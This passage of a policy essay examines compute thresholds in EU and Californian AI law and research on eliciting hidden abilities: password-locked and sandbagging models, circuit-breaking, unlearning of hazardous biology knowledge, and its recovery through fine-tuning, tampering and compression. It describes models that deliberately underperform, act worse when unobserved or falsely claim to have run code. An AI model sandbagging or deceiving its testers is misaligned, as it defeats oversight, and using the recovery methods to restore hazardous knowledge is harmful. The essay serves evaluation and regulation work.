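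### When the data make the count misleading

In the earlier example of the twin chemistry models, a compute threshold covers too much because it applies to the filtered twin as well as the original. The Commission does consider training data at its lower threshold. A model that can only play chess or transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even at 10²⁴ FLOP. But removing one subject from a broad collection of text does not make a model that narrow.

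Applying a compute threshold to a model trained on filtered data is a mistake, but it does fairly little harm. A developer that can pay for a large training run can afford the main duty, which is to test the model, and the tests should show that it needs few safeguards in chemistry. The bigger problem is that the threshold gives developers no relief for filtering their data, so it misses a chance to encourage a safeguard that experiments on open-weight models indicate is among the hardest to undo after release.

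Data can also make the count misleading in the other direction, because a model learns more per operation from better text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of the public datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 could get the same results with about 1/44 of the compute needed in 2019.

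Patel and Han measured results on fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, and their largest compute budget was a millionth of the EU threshold. The gain may be much larger or smaller for leading models. Still, if efficiency keeps improving at all, a fixed threshold will leave out increasingly capable models.

### Abilities added after pre-training

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to express later improvements in terms of compute. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, they reviewed published results on prompting, tools, supporting software, choosing among several answers, and generating better training data. For each technique they estimated the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the technique:

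compute-equivalent gain = training compute needed without the technique ÷ training compute actually used

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then gives it tools that have a gain of 5 on hacking tasks. The model then performs those tasks like one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but a law with a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP does not cover it. The estimates of gain came from the models and benchmarks of the time, and a gain on one task may not carry over to another.

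The measure also fails for suppressed abilities, because no increase in pre-training compute is equivalent to a successful jailbreak. If a developer used ten times the compute and then applied the same refusal training, the larger model would refuse too.

Since 2023, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two were about equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

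Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on several measures around the time developers expanded reinforcement learning and gave models more computing time to reason. Because these changes came within a few months of each other, their effects are hard to separate. The coding benchmark WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

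European and Californian law both count the developer's own reinforcement learning toward the threshold, so a developer cannot stay below it by moving work from pre-training to reinforcement learning. A total in FLOP may still understate the effect of reinforcement learning if each operation adds more ability than one used in pre-training.

Training compute counts can leave out much of the compute behind a distilled model, which is a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one. The EU guidelines count the compute used to generate private training examples, including any the developer discards, but not the compute used to train the larger model. Suppose a company spends 10²⁴ FLOP generating examples with a model that took 10²⁷ FLOP to train, then another 10²⁴ training a small model on them. The official total is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the European threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance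 of AI Compute* (2026) describes distillation as a way to get comparable capabilities while staying under thresholds. Whether suppressed abilities carry over depends on the examples, since a helpful-only model's answers might contain a great deal of chemistry that a chatbot's refusals leave out.

Computing time at use escapes the count altogether. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold rules and finds that none attaches a duty to it. The paper suggests that a model might reach with 10²⁴ training FLOP, many attempts and longer reasoning what would take 10²⁶ FLOP in a single pass. That is an illustration, not a measurement. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a rough measure that includes both kinds of compute:

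capability ≈ *a* × log(training compute) + *b* × log(compute at use)

If the weights *a* and *b* were equal, a hundred times more compute at use would make up for a hundred times less training compute. Compute at use is hard to regulate because users decide how long to run a model, and nobody can limit how long a downloaded model runs. It is therefore better to treat compute at use as part of the elicitation effort that testers must allow for than as a fixed property of the model.

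### The 2026 fall in pretraining loss

Another measure of progress is how well a model predicts unseen text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist argues that companies should compare models this way and use the results in shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). The measure, called pretraining loss or log-perplexity, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

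Developers measure loss on the base model, before refusal training, so later suppression cannot affect the measurement. Loss also reflects improvements in data and methods, which training compute does not capture.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models give to the correct token is now rising by about 17 percent a year, compared with 2 percent before.

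If better methods explain most of the fall in loss, models are improving faster than their compute totals suggest, and compute thresholds are becoming less informative. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and spare computing capacity in quick succession. If so, some of the improvement came with larger compute totals, which thresholds do register. To tell these explanations apart, regulators would need to know how much compute went into each model as well as its loss.

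The measurement is also open to doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of unseen text was small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which can affect the scores. Mowshowitz still thinks the acceleration is probably real.

Loss would be a poor replacement for compute in a law about latent capability. Mowshowitz observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, also stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic worries that a limit on pre-training would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its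 own alignment problems.

Loss also depends on the test text. The twin chemistry models would probably have about the same loss on OpenAI's code. A regulator could measure loss on chemistry papers instead, but that would be a capability test, and the developer could not know the result before training.

### Fine-tuning below every threshold

Some laws and guidelines set a separate compute threshold for changes to an existing model, mainly to settle who is responsible when one company modifies another's model. A mid-2024 version of SB 1047 set this threshold at 25 percent of the original model's training compute. The final version replaced the percentage with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a cost of more than $10 million.

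Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a model does not normally take on a provider's duties if the modification uses less than one-third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning falls below this threshold. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute of a model with systemic risk, the threshold is one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

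SB 53 sets no separate compute threshold for fine-tuning. It adds the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run, so a developer can't split one large project into several small ones to stay under the threshold. An outside developer who fine-tunes published weights is treated differently, because the law defines a frontier developer as someone whose own compute, used or intended, is enough to pass the threshold.

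Suppose somebody downloads the 100-billion-weight model described above and fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens, about a hundred books' worth of text. By the same formula, this takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷, or 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is 0.000006 percent of 10²⁶, and less than a millionth of the compute used to train the model. At the chip speed and efficiency assumed in the EU guidelines' examples, it is about 3.4 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. A model this large would not fit on one chip, but 32 chips could finish in about six minutes.

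| Rule | Compute needed to reach the line | Multiple of the fine-tuning in the example |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, mid-2024 version | 25 percent of the original, so at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model above 10²⁶ | About 4 million |
| SB 1047, final version | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and more than $10 million | 5 million |
| EU guidelines | One-third of the original, or 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP here | 500,000 |
| SB 53 | Enough to bring the combined total to 10²⁶, or 9.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP more | About 15 million |

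The European rule also misses much larger efforts. In the earlier invented example, $2 million of retraining taught chemistry to a model that had never learned it. If all of that money were spent on chips at $2 an hour, it would buy about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well short of the rule's one-third threshold.

The Commission justifies its compute threshold by saying that it expects a modification that large to change a model significantly, in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. This reasoning is sensible for new abilities that require a lot of training, but not for suppressed ones. A tiny amount of training can greatly change what a model will help with, and the original provider can easily foresee the change because its own testers can make it first. The duty to consider such fine-tuning therefore has to fall on the original provider.

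Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists the limits in proposed international agreements. The strictest specific limit on post-training is 10²³ FLOP, almost 17,000 times the compute used for fine-tuning in the example. A limit low enough to cover that fine-tuning, which took six minutes on 32 chips, would also cover companies that fine-tune a model to answer customers' questions about their orders.

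## Experiments on models with deliberately hidden abilities

The fine-tuning in that example costs very little, but the calculation cannot show whether so little training would bring back an ability. Commercial models are poorly suited to testing this because, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes, a latent ability can look the same as an absent one to anyone who compares only what models demonstrate.

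Researchers get around this by hiding an ability themselves. They take a model that is good at a task, such as programming, and train it to do well when the prompt contains a password and badly when it does not. The password gives no help with the task, so a good score with it shows that the ability is still in the weights. The researchers then try to recover the ability without the password and compare the result with the answer they already know:

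recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) ÷ (score with the password − locked score)

Suppose a locked model solves 10 percent of a set of problems without the password and 60 percent with it. If fine-tuning raises the score without the password to 50 percent, it has recovered 40 of the 50 hidden percentage points, or 80 percent. Recovery can slightly exceed 100 percent because training can improve a model as well as unlock it.

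### The 2024 experiments

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced password-locked models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* to study when fine-tuning reveals an ability that prompting misses. Their main experiments used open-weight models from DeepSeek and Mistral, with about 7 billion weights, on four tasks: writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining what is wrong with a faulty program, and answering multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Without the password, each model imitated a much weaker one, making ordinary mistakes rather than refusing or printing nonsense. Testers could easily take these mistakes for a lack of ability.

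The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on examples of good answers, which GPT-4 wrote for programming and mathematics. On tasks with long answers, training many times on a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a whole program gives the model more information than a single-letter answer and is harder to memorize.

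Explaining faulty programs was a partial exception. Fine-tuning quickly raised the model's score, but it stayed well below its score with the password, probably because the model could not closely imitate the reference explanations. Recovery was nearly complete on every task when the researchers instead used demonstrations from the strong model that the locked one imitated when given the password, but an outside investigator would not have those demonstrations.

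Unlocking one subject often unlocked others. After training on 512 demonstrations from a single category of mathematics, the models did as well across all categories as they did after training on a mixture of categories. In a model with both programming and mathematics locked, demonstrations of one also unlocked the other, even when each had its own password. Transfer between multiple-choice subjects was less consistent. Demonstrations from a subject that had not been locked were not very effective.

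A later experiment suggests that training a model on one task does not always restore a hidden ability at another, so a regulator could not rely on training in harmless chemistry to reveal a model's knowledge of nerve agents. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK's AI Security Institute in which one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed without a password, and another team had to identify those two. A single correct demonstration of the tested task fully unlocked both, although the investigators ran out of time to try this on one of them during the contest. That model underperformed only on hacking challenges, and training it on other tasks barely changed its hacking score. Someone who suspects a developer of hiding a particular ability may therefore need a demonstration of that ability.

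Taylor and colleagues also trained the locked models not to refuse harmful requests. Refusals almost disappeared, but none of the hidden performance came back, and most scores fell. Helpful-only models are made with similar training, which may also leave other kinds of suppression in place.

Even with fine-tuning, the investigators classified only two of the five models correctly, because some unlocked models also improved after one demonstration. Even a single demonstration can teach a model something new. In tic-tac-toe, the computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win nearly every game by copying the moves it had seen. The hacking model improved by about 35 points after training, but the password had raised its score by only 13, so the model probably learned at least some of that gain during training.

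*Bits That Count* offers a way to measure the difference between eliciting an ability and teaching it, by estimating how much generalizable information a model takes in during training. If the model already has the ability, a few bits from one example can be enough for it to reach a large share of its best performance. A regulator could use such a measure alongside a control model.

### When good demonstrations are missing

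GPT-4 could write good demonstrations because it was much better than the locked models. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model. The locked models then outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below their scores with the password, and adding more Llama 7B answers did not close the gap. The researchers point out that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

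Testers who cannot write a good answer may still be able to recognize one, so another experiment used a form of reinforcement learning. In each of 50 rounds, the locked model wrote 640 solutions and the researchers trained it on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining faulty programs. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

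The method also needs a reliable way to identify correct answers. A computer can run a program and check its output, but a regulator has no comparably quick and safe way to check a plan for making a pathogen. Experts could judge the plan's plausibility, but the training would then reward plans that convince experts, whether or not they would work in a laboratory.

Fine-tuning on poor demonstrations can still recover a hidden ability. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested models on finding security flaws in computer code. Their password-locked model found 0.7 percent of the difficult flaws. They then fine-tuned it very briefly on answers from a weaker model that found only about 10 percent. Afterward, the locked model found 61 percent, close to the 71 percent found by the original, unlocked model.

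But the same training lowered the original model's score from 71 percent to 24 percent. Training on bad answers can apparently both unlock a hidden ability and damage it, and a tester who doesn't know how strong the lock and the ability were at the start cannot tell how much of each has happened. If a commercial model scores low after such training, the demonstrations themselves may have lowered its score.

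### Sturdier ways of hiding an ability

An ordinary password lock is fairly easy to break, so it is a weak test of elicitation methods. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) added circuit-breaking, a technique that changes a model's internal processing as well as its output. Without the password, the model's internal activity no longer follows the pattern it would normally use to answer.

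Hofstätter and colleagues compared three ways to recover the hidden ability: prompting, fine-tuning, and steering (directly altering the numbers inside a model while it runs). On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the actual ability of both the ordinary locked models and the circuit-broken ones, while steering failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked for the circuit-broken models. Combining methods seemed to help, and the researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever testers have the necessary access.

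In August, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) revisited these results in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, testing eleven password-locked models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion weights. Fine-tuning recovered 90 to 103 percent of the hidden performance on school science questions, and a new kind of steering recovered 94 to 101 percent. The new method sets part of the model's internal activity to the value it has when the model answers normally, rather than pushing the activity in some direction. So steering's earlier failure on multiple-choice questions was partly due to the particular technique used.

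The new technique can also work across subjects. Given a few examples of locked and unlocked behavior on school science, it recovered about 90 percent of a hidden ability to answer questions about hazardous subjects. Testers could therefore investigate dangerous knowledge without writing dangerous demonstrations. However, unlocked examples are difficult to get, and in this experiment they came from using the password. A version that did not use the password recovered only about 28 percent, and a setting learned from one way of hiding abilities did not reliably work on another.

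Circuit-breaking was much harder to undo. Le and colleagues built their own circuit-broken model, and none of the methods they tried on it, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19 percent of the hidden performance. With the password, the model still scored within four points of the original, so the ability was certainly in the weights. Even a failure after fine-tuning would therefore have misled a tester about whether the model had the ability. Finke and colleagues likewise found that researchers can make artificially hidden abilities much harder to recover, though enough further training still recovers them.

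The same work shows that multiple-choice scores can overstate how much of an ability has been recovered. On one of the circuit-broken models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, the new steering technique appeared to recover 89 percent of the ability when the researchers looked only at which letter the model favored. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and genuine recovery was 35 percent.

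### A weaker result for fine-tuning

The most recent comparison seems to contradict the 2024 finding. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (November 2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues studied attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one part of a text to another. They recorded which heads tended to be active together when a model answered normally and when it underperformed. During underperformance, heads that usually worked as a group became less connected. The researchers then trained small adjustments to only the heads that had lost the most connections.

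They tried this on the models from *The Elicitation Game*, which are versions of the open-weight model Mistral. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions each model answered correctly. Guessing among four options would score about 25 percent.

| Method | Password-locked, base model | Password-locked, chat model | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
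| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Supplying the first words of the answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Adjusting the selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

Standard fine-tuning recovered only part of the ability in the password-locked models and very little in the chat model. But five examples in the prompt, without any training, produced scores of 58 and 51 percent. The ability was evidently not hard to reach, so the low fine-tuning scores were due more to the fine-tuning than to the lock.

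The most likely explanation is that the training used too few demonstrations, and on the wrong subject. Multiple-choice questions were the only task for which Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred demonstrations. Niyigaba and colleagues used four in their main experiments on other models, and if they used about as few here, the 2024 results suggest that recovery would be only partial. Their demonstrations were also general-knowledge questions, whereas Hofstätter and colleagues had locked the models on questions about hazardous subjects, and the 2024 experiments found that training outside the locked subject worked poorly. The locks differed too, since the models from Hofstätter and colleagues had learned to give wrong answers, while the 2024 models had learned to imitate a weaker model. This explanation is inferred from the two designs, and nobody has yet tested it by repeating the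 November experiment with several hundred questions on the locked subject.

Small sets of demonstrations also gave erratic results. In a separate test, Niyigaba and colleagues instructed a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to answer incorrectly and then fine-tuned it on four demonstrations in five separate runs. Its average score on general-knowledge questions was 64 percent, with a standard deviation of 19 points between runs. With sixteen demonstrations, the average was 74 percent and the standard deviation was 2 points. If a developer fine-tuned a model once on four demonstrations and reported a low score, that score would be weak evidence that the model lacked the ability.

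### Abilities and tendencies

Fine-tuning can also help show what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. Almost any chatbot can write an angry reply to a user, because its training data included plenty of angry text, but few tend to. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, also published in November, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to detect such tendencies when they appear only in circumstances that testers have not thought of.

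Their method is to train a model on examples of the unwanted behavior while allowing only a small, randomly chosen share of the adjustable weights to change. If the model already has the tendency, a small change should be enough to bring it out. If it doesn't, the training has more to build and should progress more slowly. The researchers measure this as a ratio:

recovered behavior = score after training a share of the weights ÷ score after training all of them

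The researchers first made five models that misbehaved only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answer. One left out warnings about obvious dangers. For each model, they made a control that always behaved well. Using ten prompting attacks, they could not tell the misbehaving models from their controls. After they trained 5 percent of the weights on 450 examples, each misbehaving model showed its particular misbehavior more strongly than its control did.

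The method also worked on a tendency that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Training 5 percent of the adjustable weights gave a ratio of 0.64 for this behavior. The ratio was zero for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had never found the model doing.

The share of weights trained is critical. When the researchers trained too few, the models learned nothing, and when they trained all of them, models with and without the tendency both learned the behavior. Full fine-tuning is therefore suited to testing what a model can do, while limited fine-tuning gives some evidence of what it tends to do. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2025) shows that when an ability is already present, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen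 weights can recover up to half of a performance gap.

This distinction matches the one between capabilities and propensities in the EU's Code of Practice. But a regulator could not yet rely on limited fine-tuning as a legal test, because Kane and colleagues have not established how often it gives false alarms or misses a tendency. It also finds only behaviors for which the tester already has examples.

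### What carries over to the law

Regulators will not encounter models locked with a research password, so the value of these experiments depends on how closely the lock resembles the ways developers suppress abilities in practice. A password lock may be easier to undo than real suppression. Greenblatt and colleagues trained most of their models to be good at the task shortly before hiding the ability, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. The lock can also be a simple rule that depends on a few characters, whereas a commercial model's behavior may depend on context in much more complicated ways.

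They tested one part of this concern with very small models of 18 million weights, trained on a made-up task. Some models learned the task first and acquired the lock later through fine-tuning, while others learned both together from the start. Unlocking the second group took two to four times as much data, though the amount was still small. Suppression that begins in pre-training may therefore be more durable than suppression a developer adds at the end, but these models are too different from commercial ones to show how much more durable.

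Other differences point the opposite way. A developer that trains a model to refuse wants to stop customers from getting certain answers, and usually has no reason to defeat its own testers. The refusal is also visible, so testers know where to look. Circuit-broken models are closer to what a company might build to get past an inspection. The 2024 results are probably a fair guide for an honest developer that uses ordinary refusal training, and a little fine-tuning should reveal most of the suppressed abilities. They are a poor guide when a developer is trying to deceive a regulator, or when a model underperforms on purpose, as future models might. Unlearned models fall between these cases, because the developer means to remove the knowledge but may only hide it.

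Positive findings from these experiments are more informative than negative ones. If a single demonstration restores most of a model's skill at a dangerous task but does not improve a control model, a developer could hardly dispute that the model is "easily" modified in the sense of Executive Order 14110. A test that fails to restore the skill gives only a lower bound on the model's ability, and the November results show how much that bound can depend on the number of demonstrations, their subject and the number of runs. A law that required fine-tuning without requiring developers to report these details would allow very weak tests.

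Regulators could also use password locks to test a company's elicitation team. Before the company relied on a negative result, it could lock a harmless skill in a copy of its own model and show that the team could recover the skill without the password. A team that failed should not report that the model lacks a more dangerous skill. Success would be weaker evidence, because the dangerous skill might be hidden in a different way, but the exercise would catch the worst cases of under-elicitation at modest cost.

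It would not solve the problem of missing demonstrations. A government can hire virologists to write examples up to the level of the best it can find, though it would then have a collection of dangerous documents to keep secure. But if a model knows a method of attack that no expert knows, nobody can be hired to demonstrate it. That is no longer a remote possibility in cybersecurity, where models have already done original research.

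The gap matters least for amateurs, whose demonstrations are no better than the regulator's. A foreign state may have experts the regulator lacks, and a model acting on its own doesn't need demonstrations.

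## Experiments on removing hazardous knowledge

If a developer could delete a dangerous ability, nobody would need expert demonstrations to check whether the model still had it. Unlearning and data filtering both aim to delete such abilities. Most unlearning methods that researchers have tested since 2024 only hid the knowledge, and a little retraining brought it back. Filtering has held up much better, at least for facts about biology.

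### What a chance-level score means

Most of this research tests models with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the set, which cost more than $200,000 to assemble. Publishing questions about dangerous knowledge would have helped attackers, so specialists wrote questions about knowledge that leads to it, resembles it or forms part of it. For example, the biology questions cover techniques for reconstructing viruses, but not instructions for making smallpox.

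Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. A model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. To check whether the public questions are a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge, they used 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning.

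They also introduced an unlearning method that trains a model so that its internal activity on hazardous text moves toward that of a novice, while its activity on ordinary text changes little. The biology score of Yi-34B, an open-weight model, fell from 76.3 to 30.9 percent, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 72.9 to 69.0. But a smaller model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. The researchers did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the lost knowledge.

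Early tests of durability were encouraging. A probe of the unlearned model's internal activity did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for jailbreaks broke the original model in under 50 steps but produced only gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500. However, the search covered just one biology question and one cybersecurity question, and neither test involved retraining the model.

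A score near 25 percent shows only that a model does not pick the right answers under the test's conditions. The knowledge may still be in the weights, as it was in the password-locked models. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) mentions an earlier unlearning method that other researchers got around partly by changing the format of the questions.

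Higher scores are also hard to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology questions, so a program that knows no biology could outscore an unlearned model that still has the knowledge. To reduce this problem, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions. They also made a version that scores each answer separately, so the model cannot compare the options.

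### The relearning test

Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it had dated from 1949 instead, and the training data had said so. If unlearning really removes the date, the final weights should be the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols:

*I(U(θ); Y)* = 0

Here *Y* is the correct answer, *θ* denotes the weights after ordinary training, and *U(θ)* denotes the weights after unlearning. *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A value of zero means that no method could work out the answer from the unlearned weights.

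No one can calculate this for a real language model, so the relearning test estimates it by trying to get facts back:

1. The testers collect facts that the model knows, chosen so that learning some of them does not help anyone guess the others. Dates of unrelated events work well.
2. They apply the unlearning method to all of the facts.
3. They randomly divide the facts into a training group and a held-out group. Deeb and Roger put 628 in the first and 157 in the second.
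4. They fine-tune the unlearned model on the training group only.
5. They question the model about the held-out group.
6. They fine-tune the original model on the same training group, question it in the same way, and compare the two.

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts ÷ original model's accuracy on them, both after fine-tuning

The fine-tuning data doesn't include the held-out facts, so apart from lucky guesses, correct answers about them must come from knowledge already in the weights. As a control, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never been trained on a set of invented birthdays and fine-tuned it on some of them. Its accuracy on the rest never exceeded 31.2 percent.

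The study tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. For knowledge from pre-training, including WMDP facts, models recovered at least 88 percent of their original accuracy whenever unlearning had preserved their general performance. Guessing inflates this figure somewhat. If the original model scored 65 percent, an 88 percent recovery would mean a score of about 57. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing from both scores lowers the recovery to about 80 percent.

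Stronger unlearning did not prevent retraining from recovering the unlearned knowledge. In one experiment, researchers unlearned historical dates so aggressively that accuracy on material the model was meant to keep fell to 25 percent, and retraining still recovered the dates.

However, two of the three methods kept recovery below 35 percent for the invented birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning. A developer that demonstrates unlearning on newly fine-tuned facts could therefore make it look more effective than it would be at removing virology knowledge learned in pre-training.

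A model that passes this test may still contain the knowledge. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, uncovering some facts might not uncover the others. The test also works poorly for skills, because someone who practices one part of programming gets better at the rest. A developer could use the test to support a claim about particular facts, but not a claim that its model can no longer write malicious code.

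### Retraining as a worst-case estimate

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared many ways of recovering unlearned knowledge. They applied eight unlearning methods to the biology knowledge of Llama 3 8B and saved copies at several stages. Including one model released by another team, they had 65 models, and they attacked each in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, while the other six tampered with the model itself, for instance by altering its internal activity, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it.

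The table shows the best version from five of the methods. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of WMDP biology questions answered correctly. The last gives a score out of 100 for the quality of the model's conversation.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 78 |
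| RMU, from the creators of WMDP | 26 | 34 | 57 | 68 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 76 |
| Circuit-breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 76 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 78 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 12 |

Every method that left the model usable lost more than 30 percentage points of its effect to the strongest attacks. The fine-tuning used only 128 examples and 16 training steps at most, with each step adjusting the weights after processing a batch of examples. A single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Only TAR, which trains a model against simulated attempts to relearn, resisted the attacks, but it left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

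Circuit-breaking had been very hard to undo in the password-locked model that Le and colleagues built, but here a few steps of fine-tuning undid it. A regulator could not assume that a technique is durable in one model because it was durable in another.

The models were fine-tuned on biology papers, but learning new material from those papers is unlikely to explain much of the recovery. O'Brien and colleagues used the same kind of papers to train models that had never learned the material, and those models' scores stayed low for thousands of steps.

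Tampering tests are relevant to open-weight models, but Che and colleagues also suggest using them on closed models, much as engineers design buildings for greater loads than they expect. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much hazardous knowledge as the best prompt attack. The same was true of 60 models when the UK's AI Security Institute tried its own private prompt attacks. If a developer fine-tunes its closed model and recovers very little, it has some reason to expect that new jailbreaks will also recover little.

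This pattern comes from one family of small models, and the exceptions show that fine-tuning does not set a guaranteed upper limit. Fine-tuning can also greatly overestimate the danger of a closed product. The circuit-broken model scored 28 percent with prompts alone, barely above guessing, and 66 percent after tampering. A law that relied on the 66 percent figure would treat the model as knowledgeable even if its users could get almost nothing out of it. That may be right if theft of the weights is a serious concern, but legislators would have to make that choice explicitly.

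### Recovery without hazardous material

Fine-tuning an unlearned model on harmless text can accidentally restore the removed knowledge. An earlier explanation was that the new text covers a related subject. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that similar sentence structure matters more. They took a model that had learned facts about 200 fictional authors and made it unlearn ten of them. They then retrained it either on other facts about those ten or on questions about different authors' names, worded much like the questions about the forgotten names.

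The similar wording consistently brought back more of the forgotten names. In one comparison, training on similarly worded questions recovered names within a few steps, while training on other facts about the same ten authors recovered nothing even after many. In a separate test on Harry Potter, meaningless filler text restored about as much knowledge as text about the novels. Rewording the material in many ways before unlearning it was a partial remedy.

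A company that fine-tunes an unlearned model to answer customers' questions could therefore revive hazardous knowledge without using any hazardous data. Screening customers' training files for dangerous subjects would not catch this. The size of the risk is uncertain because the model learned the facts about fictional authors through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that such facts respond differently to unlearning. But O'Brien and colleagues saw a similar effect with real biology knowledge, when fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit-breaking.

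Compressing a model can restore unlearned knowledge without any training. To save memory, people often store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) calculate in *Forgetting That Sticks* that the smallest gap between these values in Llama 3.1 8B is about 0.00084. The unlearning methods they tested spread their changes over so many weights that the typical change was 47 to 828 times smaller than this gap. Most weights therefore round to the same value they would have had without unlearning.

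In tests by Sadhu and colleagues, compression raised scores on hazardous questions by up to about 5 to 7 percentage points for the methods that had suppressed the knowledge effectively. Most of the methods that survived compression had barely changed the model. Sadhu and colleagues also cite a 2025 conference paper that reported recovery of up to 83 percent. Their own method concentrates the changes in about 3 percent of the weights and makes each change large enough to survive rounding. With this method, compression lowered the biology score by another 4 points.

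A rise of 5 to 7 points is small compared with what fine-tuning can recover, but it requires no skill or data. A developer could also honestly report a test of the full model while most users ran a compressed version that scored higher on hazardous knowledge. A test of removal should therefore cover the compressed versions that people are likely to use.

### Methods that slow recovery

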